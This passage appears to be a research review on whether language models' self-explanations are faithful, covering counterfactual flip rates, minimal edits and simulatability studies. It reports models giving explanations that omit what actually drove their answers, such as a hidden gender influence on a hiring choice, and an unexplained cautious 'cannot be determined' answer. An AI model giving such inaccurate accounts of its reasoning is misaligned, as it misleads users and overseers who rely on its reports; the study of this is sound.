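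Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*, also found a large difference between tasks. The models sorted 200 titles of food recalls into six kinds of hazard and labelled 200 short extracts from film reviews. The table shows how often the models' edits changed their answers.

| Model | Food recalls | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
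| Gemma 1.1 2B | 11% | 39% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 41% | 95% |
| Llama 3 8B | 29% | 94% |

The models usually found the right word in a recall title but did not replace it with something that would change the answer. The Gemma models tended to put asterisks around "salmonella". Llama replaced it with "E. coli", which is also a biological hazard. The prompt asked for a version that would flip the model's assessment but did not name a target label. Randl and colleagues suggest that naming one would help.

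The models also classified food recalls poorly, with F1 scores of 0.30 to 0.36, compared with 0.89 to 0.95 on film reviews. But a model can label texts well and still often fail to change its answer by editing them. Gemma 2B had an F1 score of 0.89 on film reviews, yet only 39% of its edits changed its answer.

Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, extended the work to three tasks and to models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, and again found that many edits failed. Their remedy is to sample several edits at a high temperature and test each one. On average, this was 16 times faster than SHAP. If each attempt had an independent chance p of success, the number of attempts needed for a 95% chance of at least one success would be

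$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

which is nine attempts for Llama 3 8B on food recalls and two on film reviews. Some texts are harder than others, so the real numbers would vary. Checking makes the explanations more reliable, but it also means that the model need not know anything about itself, because trial and error will eventually find an edit that works.

### Arithmetic, and the effect of an old conversation

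In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) ran the test on seven models and six datasets. Six of the models were smaller and larger versions of Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2, and the seventh was a Qwen model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. One dataset was GSM8K, a set of primary-school arithmetic problems.

In one GSM8K problem, Ken fills a box with jelly beans until it weighs 2 pounds, adds enough brownies to triple the weight, adds another 2 pounds of jelly beans, and then doubles the weight with gummy worms. The answer is (2 × 3 + 2) × 2 = 16. If the target answer were 20, the model could change the second addition of jelly beans from 2 pounds to 4. To pass the test, it has to work backwards from the target to a new problem, then solve that problem correctly in a new session.

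The models almost always failed. In a new session, they gave the target answer to between 0% and 13% of the edited problems, depending on the model. With the earlier conversation still in view, they did so for between 17% and 86%. That conversation contains the target number, so a model can repeat it without solving the edited problem. Testing only in the original conversation could therefore make a model that nearly always fails look fairly reliable.

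The GSM8K result is weak evidence that the models lack self-knowledge. A person who often makes arithmetic mistakes would also write problems that don't have the intended answer, even if they understood their own habits well. A sentiment edit leaves much more room for error, since any clearly hostile review would work.

The effect of size in this study was modest. The larger model of a family did better than the smaller one in 12 of 18 comparisons, although the paper's discussion suggests that size made less difference. If size had no effect, the larger models would do at least that well about 12% of the time by chance. The comparison is also untidy because Gemma 9B often returned no edit at all. (These figures come from the preprint of February 2025, which Dehghanighobadi and colleagues revised for publication that November.)

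### Larger models flip their answers more often

Kalyvas and colleagues provide stronger evidence on model size, in a study that appeared in September 2026 but used models from 2024. They tested four Llama 3 models and six Qwen 2.5 models on film reviews and on a two-answer version of SNLI, where the task is to decide whether the hypothesis follows from the premise. The models edited the review or the premise. The table gives flip rates for the plain prompt.

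| Model | Film reviews | SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 3% | 22% |
| Llama 3B | 44% | 21% |
| Llama 8B | 80% | 65% |
| Llama 70B | 82% | 87% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 17% | 53% |
| Qwen 3B | 22% | 55% |
| Qwen 7B | 65% | 80% |
| Qwen 14B | 81% | 84% |
| Qwen 32B | 92% | 95% |
| Qwen 72B | 94% | 94% |

Across all models, tasks and prompts, the rank correlation between model size and flip rate was 0.87, where 1 would mean that a larger model always had a higher flip rate. The flip rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. It cannot keep rising at that pace, since Qwen 32B is already above 90% on both tasks. A second analysis in the paper instead estimates the odds of a flip, which roughly double each time the size doubles. On that estimate, three successive doublings in size would raise a flip rate of 50% to 67%, then 80%, then 89%.

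Small models may fail for reasons that have little to do with their ability to explain themselves. Llama 1B changed about half the text of each film review, but its answer changed for only 3% of them. It may give the same answer to nearly every review, or its edits may not reverse the opinion. It's hard to tell because the paper does not report how accurately the models labelled the original texts.

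Larger models were also more likely to edit the words that people consider important. Human annotators had marked the evidence for the correct label in each text, and the share of a model's changes that fell inside the marked passages had a rank correlation of 0.78 with model size. Kalyvas and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models are better at locating the evidence behind their own decisions. It could equally mean that larger models are better at both classifying and editing texts the way a person would, and so their edits are consistent with their classifications more often.

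This study aimed each edit at the opposite of the model's answer, so it could keep texts that the model got wrong. In an example from its appendix, the model answers that "A dog is chasing a ball across a grassy field" follows from "An animal is running outside". Changing "An animal" to "A cat" makes it answer "no". A careful reader would answer "no" both times, so the change in answer exposes a mistake by the model.

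### Asking for the reasons first

Kalyvas and colleagues also compared three ways of asking for the edit. The plain prompt gives the model the text and its label in a separate session. In the chat-history version, the model writes the edit in the same conversation where it gave its first answer, then labels the edited text separately. In the rationale-first version, which resembles FIZLE's guided form, the model names the important words before it edits the text. The table averages the results over the ten models and two tasks.

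| Prompt | Flip rate | Changes inside human-marked evidence | Text kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 62% | 40% | 75% |
| Chat history | 65% | 43% | 76% |
| Rationale first | 63% | 46% | 80% |

Asking for a rationale made the edits smaller and more like the ones a person would make. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that it also made them less faithful, but this depends on the comparison. The rationale-first prompt had a lower flip rate than chat history in 13 of the 20 combinations of model and task, but a higher one than the plain prompt in 11. For the three largest Qwen models, it did worse than the plain prompt on both tasks, with an average flip rate of 84% compared with 90%.

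### Using the edit to name the important words

A counterfactual might still help a model give another kind of explanation, a list of the most important words in a text. *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?*, from October 2025, tested this with Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o. In the baseline, the model labels a review and names its most important words. In the parallel version, the model receives the review together with its own counterfactual before naming any words. In the sequential version, it names the words first and can revise them after receiving the counterfactual. If the counterfactual does not change the model's answer, both versions fall back on the baseline.

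To score the words, the researchers masked them and had the model fill the gaps to reverse the review's sentiment. They then counted how often the model's label changed. They used 100 reviews from each dataset.

| Dataset and number of words named | Model | Baseline | Parallel | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 1 | Llama 3 70B | 82% | 82% | 74% |
| Amazon, 1 | GPT-4o | 69% | 69% | 68% |
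| SST-2, 1 | Llama 3 70B | 70% | 71% | 71% |
| SST-2, 1 | GPT-4o | 62% | 69% | 65% |
| IMDb, 5 | Llama 3 70B | 72% | 75% | 80% |
| IMDb, 5 | GPT-4o | 68% | 70% | 69% |

Counterfactuals helped on SST-2 and IMDb but helped little or not at all on the short Amazon reviews. Most differences are small for samples of this size. Across all the settings in the study, the largest gain and the largest loss were both eight reviews in 100.

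A high score also shows that a gap is a good place to insert an opposite opinion, which is slightly different from showing that the original word was important. In "The plot drags, but the acting is superb", a model could fill a gap at "plot" with a damning phrase and reverse the review, even if "plot" had no influence on the original label.

### Does a changed answer show self-knowledge?

On an easy task, a high flip rate doesn't show that a model has any information about how it makes its decisions. To flip a negative review, for example, the model only has to write a clearly positive one and label it positive in the next session.

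One of Madsen and colleagues' examples shows how easily a counterfactual can count as faithful. The original review calls a film about the outlaw Ned Kelly "awful" and complains about its American look and the hero's Irish accent. Llama 2 70B was told to make as few edits as possible, but it wrote a new review that praises the film as thrilling and a "must-see". In a new session it labelled this version positive, so the counterfactual counted as faithful. Almost any competent sentiment classifier would have given the same label, so the edit shows almost nothing about how Llama 2 processed the original.

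Madsen and colleagues accept that a model may not need self-knowledge for its edits to agree with its labels. The two will also agree if the model imitates people well enough at both labelling and editing texts. That would also explain why asking how "you" would classify a text worked no better than asking how "a human" would. The plain prompts in Kalyvas and colleagues' study refer only to "the classifier" or to the sentence pair, so they don't indicate that the model is explaining itself.

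Randl and colleagues provide some evidence for this account. They masked words in order of importance and recorded how soon the model's answer changed. On film reviews, the words that Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B had changed in their own counterfactuals were among the most effective at changing the answer, but so were the words marked by human annotators, who knew nothing about either model. Randl and colleagues argue that the faithfulness of self-explanations comes from their resemblance to human judgement.

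A direct way to separate self-knowledge from knowledge of the task is to give each model's edits to other models as well. If a model's edits change other models' answers just as often as its own, the flips are no evidence that it knows anything special about itself. The comparison needs at least two models that each write edits and label both sets, because one model may be a better editor and the other may change its answer more readily. It should include only texts to which both models first gave the same answer. Invented results might look like this:

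| Edits written by | Model A's answer changes | Model B's answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 80% |
| Model B | 84% | 78% |

Model A changes its own answer more often than B's, by 10 points. But B's edits also work better on A than on B, by 6 points, so A is simply easier to flip. If s_ij is the share of model i's edits that change model j's answer, the advantage of editing for oneself is

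$$\frac{(s_{AA} - s_{AB}) + (s_{BB} - s_{BA})}{2}$$

The two models' self-generated counterfactuals have flip rates of 90% and 78%, but only (10 − 6)/2, or 2 points, of that success depends on a model editing for itself.

None of the studies of self-generated counterfactuals described here reports this control. Wang and colleagues came closest in *Truth or Twist?*, where Llama 3 8B's edits to AG News articles changed Llama's own label more often than a BERT classifier's. The difference could reflect self-knowledge, but the BERT classifier may just be harder to flip, since it also detected fewer changes of topic than people did. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) compares models' self-explanations with explanations from other sources, but it measures how well they help predict a model's answers, not whether an edit changes those answers.

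The control would be most informative on texts where models disagree, or with a model that has a planted fault. On an ordinary film review, even a model with perfect self-knowledge might choose "wooden", which would change every other model's answer too. Requiring smaller edits would also make it harder to pass the test by changing much of the text, though *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) reports that models tend to either change the answer or keep the edit minimal, but not both.

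## Whether a model's own counterfactuals are minimal

When a model's edit changes its answer, a smaller edit might have changed it too. Checking this means running the model on every text closer to the original, and for most texts there are far too many. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* avoids the problem by using descriptions that give only two to four features of a person, house or patient. There are so few possible descriptions that the researchers could run each model on all of them.

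### Mapping the boundary

| Question for the model | Features | Possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Does this person earn more than $50,000 a year? | age (17 to 96), education (24 levels) | 1,920 |
| Does this house cost more than $1,500,000? | area (20 values), bedrooms (1 to 5), bathrooms (1 to 4), floors (1 to 4) | 1,600 |
| Does this patient have heart disease? | age (11 values), sex, blood pressure (8 values), cholesterol (11 values) | 1,936 |

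A template turns each combination of features into a few sentences. The test then has four steps:

1. Run the model on every combination and record its answers. Together they show exactly where its decision boundary lies.
2. Continue each conversation by asking the model to revise the data so that it would have given the other answer. The prompt lists the values each feature can take.
3. Look up the revised data in the record. The edit is valid if the model gave the target label there.
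4. Search the record for the closest combination with the target label, and compare it with the model's edit.

The lookup replaces a new session because the recorded answer comes from a separate conversation. The model doesn't have to be right about incomes or house prices, since its own answers define the boundary.

### Gower's distance and excess distance

A measure of distance for these data has to combine unlike features, such as years of age and levels of education. Gower's distance divides the change in each feature by that feature's full range, then averages the results:

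$$d(z, z') = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{k=1}^{p} \frac{|z_k - z'_k|}{\max(z_k) - \min(z_k)}$$

Here p is the number of features, and z_k and z′_k are the original and revised values of feature k. The value for education is its position in the list of 24 levels. The distance ranges from 0 for identical inputs to 1 for opposite extremes.

The excess distance is how much further the model's edit went than it had to. If z\* is the closest input with the target label, it is

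$$ED = d(z, z') - d(z, z^*)$$

In the paper's illustration, a model answers "below $50,000" for a 65-year-old who left school after 6th grade. Asked for a revision that would change its answer, it describes a 35-year-old with a bachelor's degree. The age changes by 30 years out of a possible 79, and education moves from the 9th level to the 21st, which is 12 steps out of 23:

$$d = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{30}{79} + \tfrac{12}{23}\right) = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.380 + 0.522) = 0.451$$

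Suppose (this detail is invented) that the closest person for whom the model answers "above $50,000" is also 65 but has an associate's degree, the 20th level. That person is at a distance of ½ × 11/23 = 0.239, so the edit's excess distance is 0.451 − 0.239 = 0.212, or about a fifth of the span of the data.

When asked for a minimal revision, the model lowers the age to 55 and leaves education unchanged. The distance is now ½ × 10/79 = 0.063. This edit cannot be valid, because no input closer than 0.239 has the target label.

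### Too far or not far enough

The researchers tested seven models with two prompts. In the plain prompt, they asked only for a revision that would change the answer. In the minimal prompt, they asked for the smallest such revision, explained Gower's distance, and told the model to land just across its "internal decision boundary". The table gives the flip rate, then the average excess distance of the valid edits. The two DeepSeek-R1 models are a Qwen and a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output.

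| Model | Income, plain | Income, minimal | Houses, plain | Houses, minimal | Heart disease, plain | Heart disease, minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 99% (0.15) | 50% (0.02) | 100% (0.32) | 15% (0.01) | 100% (0.19) | 32% (0.01) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% (0.14) | 15% (0.03) | 100% (0.41) | 10% (0.01) | 100% (0.30) | 25% (0.01) |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 89% (0.11) | 11% (0.01) | 92% (0.35) | 13% (0.01) | 94% (0.41) | 34% (0.02) |
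| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 93% (0.06) | 10% (0.01) | 78% (0.30) | 21% (0.03) | 91% (0.30) | 25% (0.01) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% (0.11) | 67% (0.02) | 100% (0.37) | 18% (0.07) | 100% (0.47) | 23% (0.07) |
| GPT-4.1 | 99% (0.15) | 52% (0.03) | 100% (0.38) | 19% (0.05) | 100% (0.34) | 19% (0.01) |
| o3 | 100% (0.16) | 50% (0.02) | 100% (0.42) | 40% (0.01) | 100% (0.50) | 32% (0.02) |

With the plain prompt, nearly every edit changed the answer, but most were much larger than necessary. On heart disease, o3 overshot by half the span of the data. When the target was a price above $1,500,000, o3 returned the largest possible house 46% of the time, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. Returning the same edit for so many different houses reveals little about any of them. The plain prompt does not ask for a small change, so these edits don't violate it, but they are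 what a user would get by default.

With the minimal prompt, the average flip rate fell from 97.14% to 36.30% on income, from 96% to 20% on houses and from 98% to 27% on heart disease. Most of the edits were too small to reach the boundary. The valid edits had average excess distances of 0.07 or less, but a tiny edit succeeds only when the original was already close to the boundary. The paper does not report how far the failed edits fell short.

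A fairer measure is the share of all inputs for which a model found a closest possible counterfactual. Averaged over models and datasets, this share was 2.89% with the plain prompt and 14.9% with the minimal one. No model exceeded 32% on any dataset. On the income dataset, the minimal prompt lowered the two DeepSeek models' shares, from 6.9% to 3.9% and from 19.7% to 4.2%.

Undershooting is more dangerous than overshooting because it misstates what the model would have answered. A clinician who trusted an edit that fell short might lower a patient's blood pressure slightly and wrongly expect the prediction to change. An edit that goes too far does change the answer, and it is easier to repair. A user can move the features back towards their original values one step at a time, rerunning the model after each step, and stop before the answer reverts.

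### Ruling out explanations

The researchers first checked whether the result depended on the set-up. When they tested Llama 3.3 70B with three other distance measures, including one based on sentence embeddings, its flip rate was always 100% with the plain prompt and 12–13% with the minimal one. The paper attributes these results to the house data, but its figures for Gower's distance match Llama's income results exactly. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 did not change the overall pattern, although Gemma's flip rate for minimal edits to the income data fell from 50% to 37%.

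They also had o3 write 20 versions of each prompt, and none led Llama to produce edits that were both valid and minimal. This shows that the exact wording matters little, but the plain versions could not mention the size of the edit. A prompt that asked for a modest edit and stressed that it must be valid might give results between the two extremes.

An unstable decision boundary could also explain the failures, since an edit might work in one session and not in another. To test this, the researchers had Llama answer 50 rewordings of the income question. Its answers varied only in a narrow band around the boundary, and 91.4% of the edits that had originally failed also failed under all 50 rewordings.

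Some models may fail because they cannot calculate distances accurately, but this cannot explain the failures of the three that reason before they answer (o3 and the two DeepSeek models). In a separate test, each model had to pick the closest of four houses to a given one, where guessing would be right 25% of the time. The DeepSeek models scored about 99% and o3 scored 100%, while Gemma, Llama, Claude and GPT-4.1 scored between 58% and 72%. Poor arithmetic also would not explain a low flip rate, because a model that knew its own answers but misjudged distances would still choose valid edits, though they would be further away than necessary.

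To examine the remaining ability, predicting one's own answers, the researchers read 30 reasoning traces, the text that DeepSeek-R1 70B writes before answering, from the house-price task. In these traces, the model compared candidate edits by distance but did not try to predict its own answers. It relied instead on general knowledge, such as that more bathrooms usually mean a higher price.

The researchers then gave the model a six-step plan. It had to propose an edit, predict how it would answer the edited input in a new conversation, adjust the edit based on that prediction, and choose the closest valid edit after trying at least five. The flip rate rose only from 21.4% to 23.3%, and the excess distance rose from 0.025 to 0.033. In one trace, the house had 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and three floors, one floor short of the largest in the dataset. The model predicted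 that removing 500 square feet would bring its estimate below $1,500,000, which is hard to believe.

Poor self-prediction is the only one of these explanations that has not been ruled out. However, the direct evidence for it comes from one model on one dataset, and the researchers did not measure how often the self-predictions were right. They suggest that models lack this ability because standard training never rewards them for predicting what they would do in a separate conversation.

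### Self-prediction in later studies

Later work suggests that self-prediction is still weak. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, to predict their own behaviour, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user objected. Even when the models saw the exact test questions, their predictions correlated with their behaviour at only 0.24 on average. Predictions about "capable AI agents in general" correlated with that behaviour just as well, at 0.28. The newest models' descriptions of themselves were not detectably more accurate than those of smaller models.

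In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) found some evidence that models have self-knowledge. On tasks such as predicting a particular word of a response before writing it, models generally predicted their own outputs better than other models predicted them. The researchers chose tasks on which different models tend to give different outputs, where self-knowledge should help most.

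Training can improve a simpler skill, predicting whether a given edit will change the model's answer. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) raised the correlation between predicted and actual changes from near zero to over 0.66, using Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, 2025) reports that models can state how much weight they give to different attributes in certain decisions, and that training makes these reports more accurate. A model that had accurate information about how it weighed age against education could in principle calculate its own decision boundary.

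It is less clear whether such training gives a model knowledge that an outsider could not have. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on records of each other's behaviour. Each model then predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found a closer link between a model's explanations and its own behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B to describe how its original version responded to edits, with a penalty to keep its behaviour close to that version's. Where its behaviour changed anyway, its descriptions matched the new behaviour 63% to 82% of the time, depending on the task.

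In these training experiments, the model judges an edit that someone else has chosen. To find the closest edit itself, it would also have to search through possible edits, and one wrong prediction can lead it to choose the wrong one. But a model can explain itself usefully without knowing exactly where its decision boundary is. Mayne, Kang and colleagues later found that models' self-explanations help observers predict the models' behaviour.

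### Why stronger models did no better

The boundary study found no clear relation between a model's general ability and the quality of its counterfactuals, whereas Kalyvas and colleagues found that flip rates rise steeply with model size. Part of the difference comes from the choice of models. Kalyvas and colleagues tested models from 1 billion to more than 70 billion parameters. The smallest model in the boundary study has 27 billion, and most of the study's seven models already had flip rates close to 100% with the plain prompt, which left little room for improvement. Seven models from five developers are also too few and too varied to isolate the effect of size.

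The two studies also measure different abilities. A model can change its answer by writing any input that is clearly on the other side of the boundary, and models that read and write better will do this more reliably. Making the smallest change requires locating the boundary. The results of Kalyvas and colleagues fit this account. Model size correlated strongly with flip rate, but only at 0.32 with closeness to the original in wording and 0.16 with closeness in meaning.

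Ability may still have helped on some datasets. With the minimal prompt, o3 found a closest counterfactual for 24% of houses, compared with 13% for the next-best model. But on the income data, Gemma 2 27B did slightly better than o3 on the same measure.

### From tables to ordinary text

The datasets include every combination of features, even 17-year-olds with doctorates and 500-square-foot houses with five bedrooms and four floors. Sometimes the closest counterfactual is one of these unrealistic cases, and a model that gives a more realistic one gets a worse score, even though its answer may be better for a person who wants an explanation.

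The researchers expect models to do worse on inputs with more features, because there are more ways to miss the closest counterfactual. That is plausible for larger tables but less certain for prose. In a table, a small step such as a few years of age usually has a small effect on the answer. In a film review, one word can reverse the meaning, so a tiny edit can land far beyond the model's decision boundary. A model can change "superb" to "wooden" using ordinary knowledge of English, without information about where its own boundary lies. This may be why the larger models in Kalyvas and colleagues' study were better at changing their answers to film reviews even though the prompt asked for minimal edits. Finding the closest counterfactual should still be difficult when the question is one of degree, such as whether "mediocre" would have been enough to change the answer.

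## Whether explanations help predict a model's answers to edited inputs

A model that cannot find the smallest edit that changes its answer may still be able to explain what the answer depends on. Suppose a language model labels the review of the dragging plot "positive" and explains that strong acting outweighs a slow story. A reader could use this explanation to predict the model's label for "The plot races along, but the acting is wooden", then run the model on that text to check. Simulatability is how well an observer can make such predictions. The tests can include edits that leave the model's answer unchanged, because a useful explanation should also help the observer predict when that will happen.

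### True explanations that mislead

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) tested whether free-text explanations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 help predict the models' answers to edited inputs. When asked whether it is hard to get a BLT (a bacon sandwich) in Casablanca, GPT-4 answered "yes", because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people seldom eat pork. A reader would then expect GPT-4 to answer "yes" when asked whether pork belly is hard to find there, but it answered "no". The explanation is factually correct but misleads the reader about how GPT-4 answers such questions.

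Language models wrote ten follow-up questions for each explanation. Human observers then decided which answer, if any, the explanation implied. If C* is the set of follow-up questions for which it implied one, h the observer's prediction and f the explained model, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x' \in C^*} \mathbb{1}\bigl[h(x') = f(x')\bigr]$$

On yes/no questions that require several facts, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81–84% for GPT-4. Precision was similar whether the model explained itself before or after answering. It had almost no correlation (0.01 to 0.02) with how plausible people found the explanation, so training models to write explanations that people like may not make the explanations more informative.

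A precision of 80% is hard to interpret by itself because Chen and colleagues did not measure how well observers would have done without the explanation. An observer who knows only the model's original answer can often guess its answer to the edited input.

### Measuring the gain

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne and colleagues have each observer make two predictions, one without the explanation and one with it. The difference in accuracy is the gain, a measure they take from Hase, Zhang and colleagues, in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*. They then divide it by the largest gain that was possible:

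$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

Suppose an observer predicts 60 of 100 answers correctly without explanations and 70 with them. The explanations have removed 10 of the 40 errors, so the normalised gain is 0.25. An improvement from 80 to 85 would give the same gain. A gain of 1 means the observer is always right with the explanations, and a negative gain means the observer is less accurate with them than without them.

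The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of inputs from seven datasets. Six of the datasets describe people, such as patients who may have heart disease or employees who may leave their jobs. The seventh, Moral Machines, covers decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. For the edited input, the researchers used another real record that differed from the original in at most two features, which avoids the unrealistic combinations that synthetic edits can produce. Five language models served as observers. The table shows ten of the explained models, with accuracies averaged over the observers. The last column shows the share of explanations after which all five observers were wrong.

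| Explained model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain | Misled all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8% | 70.1% | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5 nano | 69.5% | 79.5% | 32.8% | 8.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
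| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.0% | 79.5% | 26.8% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

Explanations from all 18 models helped observers predict the models' answers to edited inputs, with normalised gains from 11% to 37%. The smallest models gave the least useful explanations, but beyond a modest size, usefulness showed no clear trend with model size. The newest models in the study date from late 2025. Blandfort and Pawar later tested Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, but they measured how well models predict their own answers, not how much their explanations help an observer.

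Part of the gain comes from observers predicting fewer changes that don't happen. When the explained model's answer stayed the same, Qwen3-32B predicted a change 39% of the time without the explanation and 20% of the time with it. For Gemini 3 Flash, the best observer, the figures were 17% and 12%. The normalised gain depends on the observer as well as on the model that wrote the explanation. The reported accuracies imply a gain of 33–36% for the three weaker observers but only 23–24% for the two stronger ones.

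No explanation could have produced a gain of 100%, because models sometimes answer the same question differently on different runs. The highest possible gain was an estimated 78% for Qwen 3 32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B, so randomness accounts for only a minor part of the shortfall.

The gain also varied widely between datasets. It was 43% on diabetes and 6% on Moral Machines, where all the Gemma 3 models had negative gains. In one dilemma, staying on course would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to stay on course, and its explanation was that it would avoid taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, killing the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly, and neither model's explanation suggested that gender mattered.

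### Explanations from another model

Any sensible account of a patient's risk factors might help an observer predict a model's answers, whichever model wrote it. To test this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family, such as Qwen 3 or GPT-5, that had given the same answer. They used only observers from outside both families.

| Explained models | Gain from own explanations | Gain from another model's explanations |
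|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every model family, a model's own explanations helped the observer predict its answers better than another model's explanations did, even when the other model was stronger. This comparison resembles the control that the studies of self-generated counterfactuals lacked, and it provides some of the best evidence of self-knowledge in models. But the advantage is only 2 to 4 percentage points. Explanations from other models produced about 90% of the gain, so the observer benefits mostly from knowledge of the task.

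Mayne and colleagues suggest that the advantage may come from models having some access to their own reasoning, or from facts about their own behaviour that they learned during training. The second possibility would fit the result of Karvonen and colleagues, who found no such advantage when they trained an outside model and the model itself on the same records of behaviour. In the explanation test, the outside model was given only a single answer, so the explained model was more likely to have extra information.

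### What the explanation leaves out

A gain in prediction accuracy does not show which part of an explanation was wrong. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) try to find the faulty part by comparing the concepts a model mentions with the concepts that change its answers. In their opening example, GPT-3.5 chooses between two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. It prefers the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swap only the applicants' genders, it prefers the older applicant, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cite age, skills and character but never gender.

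In their method, GPT-4o lists the concepts in each question and writes versions in which one concept is changed or removed. The effect of concept C on the answer distribution P is

$$\text{effect}(C) = \text{average over edits of } D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(P(\cdot \mid x_{c \to c'}) \,\|\, P(\cdot \mid x)\bigr)$$

For the nursing question, the percentages give an effect of 0.70 ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 ln(0.30/0.74), or about 0.42, while the rate at which the explanations mention gender is 0. The faithfulness score is the correlation between effects and mention rates across concepts, and it is 1 if the two rise together in a straight line.

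| Explained model | Social-bias questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |

GPT-3.5 scored highest on both tasks, but each had only 30 questions and the uncertainty ranges overlap heavily, so the ranking is weak evidence. The individual cases are more informative. One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asks who is incompetent. GPT-4o almost always answers that this cannot be determined because the behaviour described is ambiguous. When the edit removes the references to the men's wealth, it often picks the man who asked for help with measurements, so ambiguity cannot be the whole reason for its first answer. Matton and colleagues suspect that safety training makes the model cautious when a question involves social groups, and the explanations do not mention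 this caution.

Explanations for the medical questions had similar omissions. In one case about a young woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice, her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's choice of treatment (0.32), but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. They always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07.

This method can find a hidden influence that no one thought to look for, but checking only whether an explanation mentions a concept is a crude measure. An explanation that cites age as a reason against a candidate gets the same credit as one that cites it in the candidate's favour, even though an observer who relied on the wrong one would make wrong predictions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* also objects that changing one concept at a time misses interactions between concepts, and that it produced medically inconsistent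 patients on breast-cancer data.

### People gain less than language models

The observers in that study were all language models, but Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, also tested 28 people, who predicted GPT-4's answers to edited yes/no questions. Explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, a normalised gain of about 5%, and their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. With 700 predictions in each condition, the two-point gain in accuracy could be due to chance. Even if it is real, it is too small to justify the increase in confidence.

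Some of the edits came from language models, and others made a specific change, such as replacing "all" with "some" or adding a relevant fact. The largest gain for people was 6 points, on questions with added facts. Participants' written comments help explain why the average gain was so small. Explanations helped when they stated a rule that applied directly to the new question. When the edit changed a condition that the explanation had not discussed, people had to guess. Persuasive details led others to wrong answers. One participant, for example, reasoned from a comparison between mail carriers and more dangerous jobs.

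Language models gained much more from the same kinds of explanation, about 31 points for a weaker observer and 15 for a stronger one, but these figures are not directly comparable with the human ones. Without explanations, the weaker model's accuracy on one set of yes/no questions was only 40.5%, which is worse than guessing. The models could decline to predict, so some of their gain may come from declining less often. On the questions people also answered, the language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time. Results with language models as observers are therefore a poor guide to what people would learn.

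### Reasons, sentences and words

The kind of explanation also matters. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared models' own explanations with attributions put into words, such as a statement that the model relied mainly on a certain sentence. GPT-5 mini predicted a model's answer to a second question about the same passage. The table shows the percentage-point gain in exactly correct predictions.

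| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Explanation written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

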